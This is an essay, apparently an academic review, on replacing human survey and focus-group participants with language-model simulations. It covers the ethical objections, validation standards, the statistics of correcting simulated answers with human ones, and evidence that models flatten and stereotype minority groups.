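Defenders can reasonably reply that Fricker's cases involve prejudice, and a health department that simulates patients because it cannot afford to survey them need not think any less of their word. Fricker does allow that a group can lose power without anyone deciding to exclude it. Its members might stop voting for a mix of social reasons, with nobody in particular to blame. Whether the charge is fair therefore depends on who gets simulated. A department that simulates everybody slights no group in particular. But if it interviews the patients who are easy to reach and simulates the deaf ones because interpreters cost extra, it has decided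 whose word is worth paying for, whatever its staff feel about deaf people. Wang and colleagues recommend asking which people a study leaves out of direct contact and why.

Fricker also distinguishes an informant, who tells others something, from a source of information, from which others can learn something without being told, as they can learn a felled tree's age from its rings. Anyone who treats people only as sources because of prejudice is treating them as objects. A survey respondent who ticks boxes from 1 to 5 is also much more like a source than an informant. But respondents can usually skip a question or complain about it, and some surveys leave a space for comments.

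Wang and colleagues think that replacing human respondents with a model does more harm on questions that only a member of the group can answer, such as what it is like to be a woman in America today, than on questions where identity has some bearing, such as immigration policy. They reason that an outsider's answer to the first kind of question is a guess about someone else's life. Members of a marginalised group have evidence about their situation that outsiders lack, and the usual way to get it is to ask them. Opponents of appeals to lived experience sometimes take this for the stronger claim that members are automatically right about their situation, but hardly any philosopher believes that, and members disagree with one another.

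A perfect simulator would, by definition, produce what women would say about their lives, including experiences that have no name yet, so a listener would lose no information. But the listener would not be hearing from a person who knows these things, vouches for them and can expect to be believed. That is a loss if being heard matters in itself, as Fricker thinks, though someone who only wants to know where the street lighting is bad may not care.

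Agnew and colleagues also raise a problem they regard as intrinsic, which is that researchers cannot trade places with a language model. With human participants, researchers assume that in the participant's place they would see roughly what the participant sees. Suppose instead that an alien walks into a laboratory and presses the button for 2 on a seven-point scale. The researcher can't add this to the data, because nobody knows whether aliens have preferences or what pressing a button means to them. The argument is persuasive about today's models, but the problem seems less intrinsic than Agnew and colleagues suggest. If researchers had found a simulator to be right thousands of times, they would have another reason to trust its answers, just as people trust a thermometer that has proved accurate.

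Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues asked whether models can replace people in studies of stereotypes, which ask participants how they see various social groups. Their paper, *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, compares answers from 193 people and five open-source models about 50 groups, each defined by a combination of identities. The models rated historically marginalised groups, such as Black, gay and transgender women, more negatively than the people did, and rated White, heterosexual, cisgender men more positively.

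Khan and colleagues measured the difference with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the ratings in one set would have to move to match the other set. If a model rated a group exactly one point lower than people did on every trait, the distance would be 1. The average distance between people and models was roughly 0.5 to 0.6, which is 1.5 to 2 times the variation from trait to trait among the human ratings (about 0.32).

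They also introduced a Fidelity Parity Ratio, which measures whether a model is about equally faithful to different groups. They set the pass mark at four fifths, the threshold American regulators have long used as a rule of thumb for spotting hiring discrimination. All five models fell below it for disability, race, nationality, language and socio-economic status.

This is useful evidence of unequal accuracy, but it captures only part of what Fricker described. The participants gave their impressions of groups, so the study tests how well models reproduce other people's stereotypes. A model could do that perfectly and still be quite wrong about what the groups themselves think. Any measure of this kind also falls to zero as the model improves, so a simulator that matched human answers for all 50 groups would score no epistemic harm, even if people stopped asking Black transgender women for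 their opinions.

### Identity as a recipe

Essentialising a group means treating membership as a fixed trait that determines what a person thinks. A persona prompt comes close to this by design, because it has the model derive an opinion from a few identity labels.

In *'Simulacrum of Stories'* (2024), nineteen researchers who interview people for a living interviewed GPT-4 on subjects they had already studied with human participants. They often found the answers plausible, and some were impressed by the detail. But the simulated participants kept explaining themselves in terms of their identities. One began an answer with "Being non-binary and Black" and went on to the need for spaces where similar people could see themselves in the media. The researchers pointed out that real participants don't always connect their experiences to their identities so directly.

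One of the researchers, called Cameron in the study, simulated an 18-year-old Latina from a low-income family in Texas who had just been admitted to an Ivy League university. She then simulated a second student, specifying only the admission. The second student had started preparing early, had plenty of resources and a supportive family, and worried mainly about deadlines. The simulated Latina's answers focused on what her community lacked. Cameron's human participants had been challenging this same picture of who belongs at such a university.

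In a silicon sample, the model is given a person's race before it answers, and that label helps produce the answer. Pollsters also sort people by race, and a table with a row for Black adults could encourage readers to think of Black adults as a bloc. But pollsters sort people after they have answered, so the table can show that race made no difference. A model can also give the same answer for every race, but race is one of perhaps six facts it is given about a person, which is a strong hint that race ought to matter.

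A perfect simulator would reproduce all the variety within a group, so it would not spread a false picture of one. The remaining objection is that its users might come to assume they can type in "disabled man, 60" and read off an opinion. This objection is much weaker than the others, and researchers can often avoid the problem. Those who only want a wide range of reactions to a product can base their prompts on hobbies, personality types or even star signs, which Wang and colleagues found gave as much range as race, gender or disability. Digital twins also avoid the problem, since researchers can sort them by group afterwards, as a pollster would.

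### Taking part

Agnew and colleagues examined 16 proposals for replacing human participants, 13 of them research papers and three commercial products. Fourteen promised speed, eight promised lower costs, and six said that simulation would protect participants from harm. Eight mentioned particular communities or traits that a model could simulate, often to make data more diverse. Agnew and colleagues find this ironic, because scientists long excluded and exploited women, racial minorities and disabled people, and simulating these groups leaves them out again.

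Their argument rests on Sherry Arnstein's definition of participation. Writing about city planning in 1969, she held that people truly participate only when they gain some power over the outcome. By her definition, a planner who holds a public meeting and then does what the planner always intended has not let anyone participate. Research participants have modest powers of this kind. They can refuse to take part, withhold data, drop out or complain, and they can report an unethical study to a regulator or a newspaper. A simulated participant does none of these things unless someone has arranged for it to, so whatever influence the participants had passes to the people running the model.

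Disability movements have made the same demand since the 1990s with the slogan "Nothing about us without us". Indigenous peoples have gone further and claim collective control over research about them. First Nations in Canada, for example, assert ownership, control, access and possession of data about their communities. A dispute in Arizona shows why accuracy doesn't settle such claims. In the 1990s, members of the Havasupai, who live in the Grand Canyon, gave blood to university researchers for what they understood to be a study of diabetes. Researchers later also used the samples to study schizophrenia and ancient migration, and some of that work contradicted the tribe's account of where it came from. The tribe sued because its members had not agreed to this research, so it did not have to show that the migration findings were mistaken. In 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 and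 return the blood.

A silicon sample avoids this sort of dispute because it has no participants who could refuse. Defenders may say that consent exists to protect participants, and here there are none. That answers the demand for individual consent, but collective consent is meant to protect the people the research describes. But requiring collective consent could let a group suppress embarrassing findings about itself, and it is often unclear who may consent on a group's behalf. Historians and statisticians also describe groups without permission all the time, and it would be bad if they had to stop. The demand for collective consent is more convincing when a study presents its results as the group's own view, since it is odd to attribute a view to people who never agreed to give one.

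Defenders can argue, with some force, that a group loses no participation if nobody was going to ask it, and that simulation might at least bring its interests into consideration. Ordinary surveys leave out many people who speak another language, live in institutions or cannot use an online form. But these are also the groups for which researchers have so far checked the method least often. In *Missing the Margins*, Sen, Lutz and colleagues (2025) reviewed 211 papers on whether language models represent different kinds of people, and 29% of the papers concluded that they do. Of these favourable papers, 30% had not compared results across or within demographic categories, and 47% drew conclusions about race without stating which racial groups they had included. Among the favourable papers that did list their groups, fewer than half included marginalised ones.

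The reply that simulation can spare people harm is better. Agnew and colleagues concede that the practical faults of models do not defeat it, because a researcher might accept a less accurate answer to spare someone distress. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) describes a simulation for emergency planning in which up to 13,000 simulated people, some of them students with accessibility needs, leave a crowded stadium. It would be wrong to stage a real panic to find out whether students in wheelchairs can get out, so the objection about lost participation hardly applies here, provided that the planners also talk to disabled students about the exits.

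Simulating respondents doesn't necessarily spare people harm when the questions are ordinary. A survey about buses wouldn't harm most disabled people, and they have often been excluded in the name of protecting them. Some communities may well be tired of researchers and glad to let a model take their place, but Agnew and colleagues suggest asking them whether they want this.

### A city asks its simulated residents about the buses

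Suppose a city wants to remove every third bus stop so that buses run faster, and to spend the savings on minibuses that disabled residents can book. It can't afford a proper consultation, so it simulates 2,000 disabled residents, and 58% of them support the plan. The council announces that most disabled residents are in favour.

The example is invented but realistic. *Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents* (2025) surveys planning systems built on language models, including one that interviews simulated residents about their "lived experiences". *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025) credits such systems with making planning more inclusive and participatory. By Arnstein's definition, they don't make planning more participatory, because they give residents no power.

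Now suppose the simulation happens to be correct. If the city had asked every disabled resident, 58% would have supported the plan, and the figures for blind people, wheelchair users and other disabled residents would have matched too. Several objections then fail. The city has not misportrayed or flattened anybody, the comparison with blindfolds no longer fits, and a measure like Khan and colleagues' would show no error.

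The council guessed correctly, but it still didn't know that the figure was right, and it would have announced a wrong one with the same confidence. This objection is about reliability, and it would be weaker if the city had tested its model on local questions that disabled residents had already answered.

The planners also chose the question. At a public meeting, a blind resident might have asked why she must book her minibus a day ahead when everyone else can turn up at a stop. The city could have changed the plan in response, and the 58% who supported the first version might have liked the second much better. A good enough model might raise the same point if planners gave it the chance, but the models in *'Simulacrum of Stories'* were not that good. A researcher who had studied transport for people with mobility problems gave the model a detailed description of a participant and complained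 that it "repeated the persona back to me".

No improvement in the model would give the other 42% back their chance to act together and bargain. People who come to a meeting can discover that they agree, form a group, find a lawyer and return the following month. They can withhold their support until the council offers something in exchange. Opponents of this plan can still protest, but they must contradict an official figure showing that most people like them disagree, and no one who contributed to that figure can explain what they meant by it. In Alcoff's terms, the council has spoken for disabled residents, which makes it harder for some of them to speak for themselves.

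Individual consent matters less in this example because the 2,000 profiles are invented and don't describe real people. It would matter a great deal if the city had used its disability transport records to build digital twins of actual residents.

An ordinary poll would not have met all of these objections either. If the city had telephoned 300 disabled residents, those residents would not have chosen the questions or met one another, and the council could have used their 58% in the same way. The demand for power is an argument for meetings, advisory boards and seats on the committee, and it counts against polls nearly as much as against simulations. A poll would still have been a modest improvement, because the city would have asked some disabled people what they thought, they could have declined to answer, and the result would have reflected what they actually said. Courtney Kennedy of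 the Pew Research Center sees this as the point of polling. She accepts that AI may get better at imitating people's answers, but says that pollsters should still ask real people, partly because polls are how leaders learn what hardships the public is going through.

How much the council has wronged its residents also depends on how it presents the figure. It could have told them that it had not consulted disabled people, that a model predicted 58% support, and that anyone who disagreed should come to the town hall on Thursday. The council would then not have presented a prediction as disabled residents' own opinion, and the woman who wants to catch a minibus without booking would have known where to object.

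## The case for limited use, corrected with human answers

On a middle view, a council that can't afford a full consultation may use simulated residents to prepare questions for real ones or to supplement a small survey of real residents, but it may not publish the model's figure in place of theirs. The money saved depends on how many people the council still has to ask, which for small groups is nearly as many as before.

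### Ranking the uses by risk

Rothschild and colleagues rank survey tasks for AI largely by how easily a person can check the result. They consider the risk manageable when a model drafts a questionnaire or summarizes the findings, because a researcher can read the text and fix it before using it. They rate analysis and data collection as high risk, and they call synthetic responses, a form of data collection, the riskiest individual task. They give a worse rating only to systems that run an entire survey, which hardly anyone uses yet.

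They also suspect that models imitate a population less accurately when that population is more expensive to reach, which would mean that simulation saves the most money on the groups it represents least accurately.

Accuracy aside, the task force doubts that synthetic responses are public opinion. Words such as "poll" and "survey" used to imply human respondents because there was no plausible alternative. A synthetic response is only an estimate of what someone might say. Rothschild and colleagues report no consensus on when, if ever, such an estimate can replace a human answer, and they ask researchers to at least distinguish the two clearly.

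For the same reason, they write "synthetic responses" instead of "synthetic samples". Pollsters have a standard framework, total survey error, for everything that can make a published figure differ from the true figure for the population. The framework assumes that people from that population answered the survey.

Synthetic responses may still be useful, but they belong with forecasts. Election forecasters also publish estimates of what people will do, and few people object because the estimates are labeled as forecasts. That label matters a great deal to a reader deciding how far to believe a percentage.

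### When a party may simulate its voters

*Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules for political parties that want to replace focus groups with simulated respondents. In a focus group, a moderator leads six to ten people in discussing a topic, and the party learns how they argue as well as what they think.

Novelli and colleagues require real people, however low the stakes, when a party wants to see how voters form and defend their views in conversation. Simulated participants tend to revert to the model's usual agreeable manner, and unusual opinions disappear. In one experiment that Novelli and colleagues cite, the simulated participants often voiced generic or stereotypical views, repeated themselves and soon ran out of new points. A party that wants to know what it has overlooked among, say, Muslim voters would learn little from a simulated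 group.

Simulation is more useful for comparing versions of a message. How much a party may rely on the comparison depends on what happens if the result is wrong.

| What depends on the result | Example | What the party needs |
|---|---|---|
| Internal learning only | A rough shortlist of slogans | Simulated voters, even ones based on a prompt alone |
| Limited decisions that it can reverse | Schedules, drafts of answers to common questions | Simulated voters based on real data, with a quick check against people |
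| Decisions that reach many voters | Paid advertising, targeting | A check against people, plus live groups or experiments before launch |

Novelli and colleagues illustrate the rules with an invented campaign with three messages. The simulated voters respond most to message A. Live groups then raise doubts about A that the simulation missed, and they prefer B. The party uses the simulation again to see how opponents might attack B, fixes a weakness on cost, and tests the new version on a final live group before buying advertisements. Because the campaign is invented, it shows how the rules would work but is not evidence that they lead to better decisions.

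A faction within a party could rerun a simulation until it got the result it wanted, which is much harder to do with live groups that take weeks to arrange. Staff who always choose the quick method may also lose the ability to interpret a real conversation, and a party can't rebuild that skill in the middle of an election. Novelli and colleagues would forbid some uses outright, including running simulations to help discourage targeted groups from voting and presenting simulated findings to outsiders as public opinion. They acknowledge that nothing enforces these rules, which therefore restrain only the parties that adopt them.

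### What a check should test

A vendor can truthfully say it has checked its simulation against human answers even if it has only compared two averages on one question. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues, 2026) proposes stricter standards. Four of the seven authors founded or work for Artificial Societies, which sells simulated audiences, and the company paid for the other three authors' time. The standards are still demanding, and one requires every study to disclose such ties.

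Kutzner and colleagues mainly object that researchers compare simulated answers with survey answers when the client wants to know what people will do. People often say they would pay for something and then don't, so a simulation that matches the survey perfectly will be wrong in the same way. They accept survey answers as the right comparison when the client, such as a pollster, wants to know people's opinions.

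Their example is an electricity supplier that wants drivers to charge their cars when wind and solar power are plentiful. The supplier should compare its simulation with meter readings separately for different kinds of household. Someone with a driveway and a home charger can wait for a cheaper hour, while a tenant who depends on public chargers may not be able to. If the simulation gets the average right but overestimates how far poorer tenants can adapt, the supplier may introduce a tariff that mainly benefits people with driveways.

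Kutzner and colleagues want researchers to name the relevant groups before they see any results, and to report the figure for the group the simulation represents worst beside the average. Researchers should also compare the spread of simulated and human answers within each group, which would show whether the simulation makes the group's members look too alike. Real people's answers shift when a question's order or format changes, so simulated respondents whose answers never shift will hide the effect of a badly worded question.

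They demand more evidence for more ambitious uses. For exploratory work, the average and spread of the simulated answers, and their sensitivity to wording, should fall within the normal human range in every relevant group. If simulated people stand in for real ones in a comparison, the relationships among their answers should also match, the simulation should reproduce known experimental effects, and the researcher needs some human answers to correct the simulated ones. Predictions require evidence from actual behaviour. The standard for exploratory work seems too strict for a pretest, because a question that sends childless people to the section on schools is broken no matter how unrealistic the simulated parents are.

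*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which compared 37 models with human survey data, finds models adequate for guessing the direction of an effect in a pilot study, but not for replacing a human sample. The best model scored 0.81 for resemblance to the human data. A simple statistical model fitted to other respondents scored 0.82, and the real answers of the same people scored 0.89.

Rothschild and colleagues warn that a successful check can stop being valid because providers change their models without notice, and that good results on one subject or population may not carry over to another. They recommend deciding in advance how much error is acceptable, repeating the check with different prompts, and including at least some human respondents whenever a model replaces people.

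These standards are hard to meet for small minorities. Kutzner and colleagues point out that 30 human respondents are too few to support a strong claim about a group, whether favourable or unfavourable. By the usual formula, the margin of error for 30 people is about 18 percentage points. Showing that a simulation is accurate for a small minority therefore requires a fairly large survey of that minority, which the simulation was meant to avoid.

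### How rectification works

The same human answers that reveal a model's error can also correct it. This is called rectification, and statisticians know the general technique as prediction-powered inference. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, trace it to methods that survey statisticians have used for decades. The basic version is

rectified estimate = (mean of many synthetic answers) + (mean of human answer − synthetic answer, among people who have both)

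Suppose the city that wants to remove bus stops has 2,000 simulated disabled residents with the same mix of traits as the real ones, and 58% of them support the plan. The city then telephones 80 disabled residents chosen at random, and 36 of them (45%) support it. When the model simulates those same 80 people from their profiles, 48 (60%) support it. The simulated figure for these 80 is 15 points too high, so the city subtracts 15 points from 58% and reports 43%.

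Rearranging the sum shows what the model contributed:

43 = 45 − (60 − 58)

The city starts with the 45% support it found among the 80 people who answered. The model estimates support at 60% among those 80 people and 58% among disabled residents in general, so the city subtracts 2 points and reports 43%. Only the difference between the model's two figures affects the result. If the model had exaggerated everyone's support by another 20 points, its figures would have been 80% and 78%, and the city would still have reported 43%.

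Rectification removes bias because both synthetic averages estimate the model's average answer for disabled residents as a whole. The difference between them averages zero over repeated samples, however wrong the model is, so the corrected estimate is right on average because the human sample's average is.

That holds only if the 80 people are a random sample of the group and the 2,000 profiles describe the same group. If the human answers come from an opt-in panel full of people pretending to be disabled, rectification will adjust the model's answers to match theirs.

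### Why precision depends on the human sample

The city can generate a million synthetic answers instead of 2,000, but this makes only the first part of the formula more precise. The correction still comes from 80 people. With very many synthetic answers, the variance of the estimate (the square of its typical error) is roughly

(variance of human answer − synthetic answer) ÷ n

where n is the number of people with both. Rectification therefore helps only if the gap between the two answers varies less from person to person than the human answers do.

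The gap between human and synthetic answers often varies more than the human answers do. Let r be the correlation between the two, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. If both kinds of answer are equally spread out, the variance of the gap is 2(1 − r) times that of the human answers. At r = 0.5, the model makes no difference to precision. At r = 0.2, the 80 interviews give an estimate only as precise as 50 interviews would without the model, so the city would have done better to ignore it.

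A tuned version avoids this. It multiplies every synthetic answer in the formula by a number λ (lambda), usually between 0 and 1, chosen to make the variance as small as possible. At λ = 0 the city ignores the model, and at λ = 1 it uses the basic version. With λ = 0.3, the city in the example would lower its 45% by 0.6 points instead of 2. At the best setting, a share r² of the variance disappears, which gives

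effective sample ≈ n ÷ (1 − r²)

The effective sample is the number of ordinary interviews that would give the same precision. The table shows the effective sample for 80 human respondents, with margins of error for a result near 50%.

| Correlation r | Effective sample | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | ±11.0 |
| 0.2 | 83 | ±10.7 |
| 0.5 | 107 | ±9.5 |
| 0.7 | 157 | ±7.8 |
| 0.87 | 329 | ±5.4 |

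If the model's answers correlate with human answers at r = 0.5, using them improves precision as much as 27 extra interviews would. At r = 0.2, the gain is equivalent to three interviews. Halving the margin of error would take a correlation of about 0.87.

Social scientists rarely predict individuals that well. In one contest that Wei and Zhu cite, 160 teams used thousands of facts about children's earlier lives to predict six outcomes at age 15. The best prediction explained about 23% of the variance in one outcome, equivalent to a correlation of 0.48, and the other outcomes were harder to predict. Wei and Zhu then tried rectification on 83 questions about opinions and health from two large American surveys, using census data for the many extra profiles. When the goal was to estimate an average, conventional statistical models trained on survey answers increased the effective sample by about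 7% to 12%, which for 80 people means only 6 to 10 extra interviews. Language models gave smaller gains.

For a minority, the correlation r must also be measured within that group. A model may do well across the whole population because its answers reflect the disagreement between Democrats and Republicans, yet fail to capture differences among Black Democrats. If flattening leads it to give every member of the group the same answer, it adds nothing to the human sample, and rectification has no benefit for that group.

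### Results on real surveys

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested rectification on three questions put to Americans: how many calories they ate in a day, whether they lived better than their parents had, and how well Supreme Court justices kept politics out of their decisions. The researchers generated answers in four ways, two with prompts and two with models they had trained further on survey data, then corrected the results with 100 human answers.

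They summarise the result as a bias of 24% to 86% from synthetic answers alone and below 5% after rectification, but the 24% comes from a comparison method that used no language model. The four language-model methods were off by 35% to 86% on average, and by 2.8% to 5.4% after the tuned correction. The effective sample grew by 1% to 7% on average across the three questions, and by 14% in the best case, the calorie question. The basic version of the correction shrank the effective sample by 32% to 43% on average, as expected from the arithmetic above when correlations are weak.

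The fall in bias is weaker evidence for the models than it seems, because a random sample of 100 people is already unbiased. After tuning, λ averaged only 0.05 to 0.3, depending on the question, so the corrected estimates were mostly the human results with a small adjustment. The models were small or inexpensive, and newer systems have overtaken them. A better model might lead to a larger λ.

Rectification also corrects only the estimate, not the synthetic answers behind it. A consultant who illustrates a corrected percentage with quotations from simulated residents still passes on any errors the model made about the real residents.

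Correcting the simulated answers with human ones partly meets the objection that nobody from the group was asked, because the city still interviews 80 disabled residents. But if it uses a gain in precision to save money, it will interview 80 people instead of 107, so 27 fewer residents will be asked.

### One correction for everyone, or one for each group

A correction fitted to the whole population can leave a minority's error in place or make it worse. Suppose a minority makes up 5% of a city, and a model overstates support for a plan by 2 points among the majority but understates it by 20 points among the minority. The citywide figure is then 0.9 points too high (0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 20). Subtracting 0.9 points from every group's figure corrects the citywide figure but leaves the minority's figure 20.9 points too low. A client who sees only the corrected citywide figure would have no reason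 to suspect the minority's error.

Krsteski and colleagues found a milder case in the calorie data, where they applied one correction to everyone and checked the errors for seven groups. The error fell for six of them, including Black respondents (from 5.8% to 3.5%), Mexican Americans (from 7.8% to 4.8%) and men (from 13.9% to 8.7%). For women it rose from 4.6% to 7.3%, probably because an adjustment large enough to help men was too large for women. If a shared correction can make results worse for half the population, a group that makes up 5% has little protection. Krsteski and colleagues also warn that sparse human data could pull a correction towards the majority's pattern and leave minority answers wrong.

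Pollsters can correct each group separately, using only its own members' answers. This works, for the reasons given above, but each group then needs its own human sample. A random survey of 1,000 people includes about 50 members of a 5% minority, and the margin of error for 50 people is 14 points. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 384 interviews. A model whose answers have a correlation of 0.3 with the human answers would reduce that number by roughly 35. For ten such groups, the pollster would still need about 3,500 interviews.

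Statisticians can compromise by moving each group's correction partway towards the overall correction, and further for groups with fewer respondents. This makes the estimates steadier, but the majority's pattern then influences the smallest groups most, which was the original objection. No single minimum number of human answers is safe for every study. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) explains that the number depends on the subgroup, how much its answers vary and several other factors.

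*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) offers a cheaper method. It averages a model's prediction with the real answers, counting the prediction as a certain number of extra respondents. That number comes from comparing the model's past errors with those of random samples. On 961 older survey questions, 16 models were worth between 6 and 23 respondents each. On 250 questions from polls published after the models' training, they were worth between 7 and 49. For a subgroup in an American weekly poll, the strongest model was worth 27 members of the group, or 163 when its prompt included the real result for the whole population.

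If that figure held for the city's disabled residents, 80 interviews would be worth 243, a far bigger gain than rectification is likely to give. But this method accepts some bias in exchange for precision. It reduces the average error over many questions, and the model may still be badly wrong on any one of them. In the older surveys, the worst tenth of the questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error. The subgroups were also defined by traits such as party, ideology and past vote. Pollsters report on these groups every week, so a model's training data probably includes a lot about them. In surveys covering Africa and Latin America, even the best model was worth only 13 to 17 respondents.

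Comparing the best model with a second one would not reliably reveal large errors, because when the best model missed by more than 5 points, the second best erred in the same direction 93% of the time.

Bang and colleagues advise pollsters to reserve human interviews for underrepresented groups and for questions where a mistake would have serious consequences. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) addresses a similar problem, which is how to decide before fieldwork begins how many people should answer each question. A pollster who followed Bang and colleagues' advice would simulate a few interviews with the majority, whom models usually describe better, and spend the money saved on finding more members of the minority.

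## Why models describe minority groups wrongly

A pollster who simulates the majority and interviews the minority assumes that models describe minorities less accurately. Some possible causes lie in the text that models learn from, some in how developers train them, and one in the persona prompt. Researchers can rarely separate these causes cleanly because the companies behind the leading models publish little about their training. The evidence is much stronger for some causes than for others.

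### Outsiders write much of the text that names a group

Most text doesn't show which groups its writer belongs to. A blind woman who reviews a restaurant online has little reason to mention that she is blind. The words "a blind person" are more common in text about blind people, such as charity appeals and news stories, and sighted people write much of that text. A persona prompt containing those words therefore tends to make the model repeat what others say about blind people.

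Wang and colleagues tested this explanation in the summer of 2023. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States and studied 16 identities, defined by race, gender, race and gender combined, age or disability. Some participants answered as members of a group, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. The researchers then had four models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open ones) answer the same questions from the perspective of each identity, 100 times per question.

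One question was what it is like to be a member of the group in America today. Others covered political topics on which the groups were likely to differ, and in a third kind, people judged, for example, whether a message was offensive. Everyone answered in their own words. Wang and colleagues deleted identity names from the answers and used six measures to check whether each model's answers were closer to those of real members or to the imitations. One measure compared each answer with the most similar answer from either set.

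The models portrayed non-binary people and people with impaired vision poorly on both of the first two kinds of question. On life in America, the models were significantly closer to the imitations in 16 of 24 comparisons (six measures for each of four models) for non-binary people and in 18 of 24 for people with impaired vision. On politics, the counts were 32 and 27 out of 48. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". The six measures all describe the same answers, so 18 significant results here are weaker evidence than 18 from separate experiments would be.

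Results for the other groups were weaker or mixed. Women and members of Generation Z were misportrayed on politics in just over half of the comparisons, and Wang and colleagues report no consistent pattern for Black or Asian people. They found no misportrayal on judging messages. On life in America, White people were misportrayed most often, in 23 of 24 comparisons. Wang and colleagues suggest that White people rarely mention their own race, so text containing the words "White person" often comes from somebody else. If they are right, this error affects any group that outsiders name more often than its members do, including many minorities but also White people.

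Authors' names appear beside their writing more often than their identities do, so Wang and colleagues tried replacing "a Black man" with a name that is distinctively common among Black men, such as Darnell Pierre. Using names usually brought the simulated answers for Black men and women closer to those of real Black men and women, though not all the way, and it failed for Black men on one of the small models. It helped less for White personas. It can't help with non-binary people or people with impaired vision, because names don't reveal those identities.

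Models also tend to write about race as an outsider might. *A Tale of Two Identities* compared 1,512 personas written by three models with personas written by people, and found that the models emphasized racial markers and overused culturally coded language. In the 2023 experiment, one of the small models began most of its answers with "Oh, girl" when it was answering as a Black woman.

### Training rewards the likeliest answer

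Suppose 60% of a group supports a policy and 40% opposes it, and a model has to guess the opinion of a member it knows nothing else about. If it guesses "support" 60% of the time, it will be right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If it always guesses "support", it will be right 60% of the time. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, prove that this holds for any number of answers. If a share pᵢ of the group holds opinion i, and the model gives that opinion with probability qᵢ, then

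chance of a match = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + ... + pₙqₙ ≤ p₁

where p₁ is the share holding the most common opinion. The model reaches this maximum only by giving the most common opinion every time (assuming no tie). A model that developers reward for correct guesses will therefore flatten a group even if it knows exactly how divided the group is.

The proof fits some kinds of training better than others. A language model first learns to predict the next word of existing text, and the usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. In the example, a model does best by giving the two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%. If it gave 95% to the majority's answer, its average penalty would rise from 0.67 to 1.23. In principle, then, this stage rewards a model for getting the disagreement right, although Wang and colleagues blame it for flattening. The later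 stages, in which developers reward whole answers that people prefer, seem a more likely cause. Suchecki and Florès cite earlier research in which this training significantly reduced the variety of a model's output.

A 2023 result from Wang and colleagues complicates this account. They tested a model whose developers had removed moralising answers from its training examples, and its answers were also flatter than real people's. But the model had still learned from examples of finished answers, so the result doesn't show how a model would answer after next-word training alone. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) compares persona prompts with OpinionGPT, a model trained further on text from particular demographic groups. Persona prompts greatly reduced the variety of answers, but OpinionGPT often showed more disagreement within a group than its members really had, so flattening is evidently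 not inevitable.

Li and colleagues measured how severe this problem can be. They divided the participants in the 2020 American National Election Studies into 395 subgroups by sex, race, education and religion, such as Hispanic Catholic men with a graduate degree. They questioned GPT-4 and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 about abortion and unauthorised immigrants. They used the probability that each model assigned to each answer, so the results don't depend on how many times they ran it. The table gives the share of subgroups in which one answer had more than 95% support.

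| Source | Abortion | Immigration |
|---|---|---|
| Real participants | 40% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | nearly 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (largest) | 80% | nearly 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40% | nearly 100% |

The smallest Llama model was less uniform, but it was also less accurate on abortion. The figures for real people probably make them look more unanimous than they are, because about 6,500 participants spread over 395 subgroups leaves an average of 16 in each, and a subgroup with one participant is unanimous by definition. Small subgroups don't explain the models' uniformity.

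In the 2023 experiment, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 typically used only three of the five ratings across 100 answers. When they answered as non-binary people, the models often described having their pronouns ignored. A real participant explained that they were transmasculine and used both "he" and "they".

A researcher can make a model's output more random by raising a setting called temperature. Wang and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature from 1 to 1.2 and then 1.4. Its wording became as varied as that of human answers only at 1.4, when it wrote nonsense, and its answers still varied less in meaning. A higher temperature makes unlikely words more likely, but that doesn't necessarily produce unusual but coherent opinions.

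### The named trait takes over

People's opinions depend on much more than a profile contains. For example, most people would guess that a woman from a small Polish town who cares a lot about nature also worries about climate change, but they would often be wrong. Models rely on such details far more heavily than is justified.

*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) compared two AI models' answers to 15 attitude questions with those of 14,000 people from the European Social Survey, 500 in each of 28 countries. In October 2026, Suchecki and Florès put the questions to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, describing each person with 31 facts: their country, nine circumstances such as age, education and health, and 21 personal values.

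The 31 facts in each profile explained 19% of the variance in real people's answers. The rest came from everything the profile left out, including personal history, passing moods and errors in filling in the survey. Among the synthetic respondents, the same facts explained 70% of the variance for Gemini and 73% for GPT-5-mini.

Part of that difference arises because synthetic answers vary less overall, which leaves less to explain. Suchecki and Florès therefore also calculated

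(share of synthetic variance that the persona explains) × (synthetic variance ÷ human variance)

The variation in answers that the persona produces, measured on the human scale, averaged 0.617 for Gemini and 0.468 for GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.192 for people. That is 3.2 times the human figure for Gemini and 2.4 times for GPT-5-mini. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination.

The persona fact closest in meaning to a question usually has the most influence on the model's answer. When the question was whether people feel personally responsible for reducing climate change, caring about nature accounted for 62% of the part of GPT-5-mini's answers that the persona could predict. The share was 25% among real people, for whom the country they lived in mattered more. When the question was whether children should learn obedience, a liking for rules accounted for 67% of the predictable part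 of GPT-5-mini's answers.

Correlations like these don't prove that the model used a fact, so Suchecki and Florès removed the three most influential facts for each question and ran GPT-5-mini again on 1,000 of the personas. About half of the variation due to the persona disappeared, and the model relied more heavily on some of the remaining facts. The effect was nearly the same whether they deleted the lines or replaced the values with "not recorded", so the shorter prompt was not the main reason for the drop.

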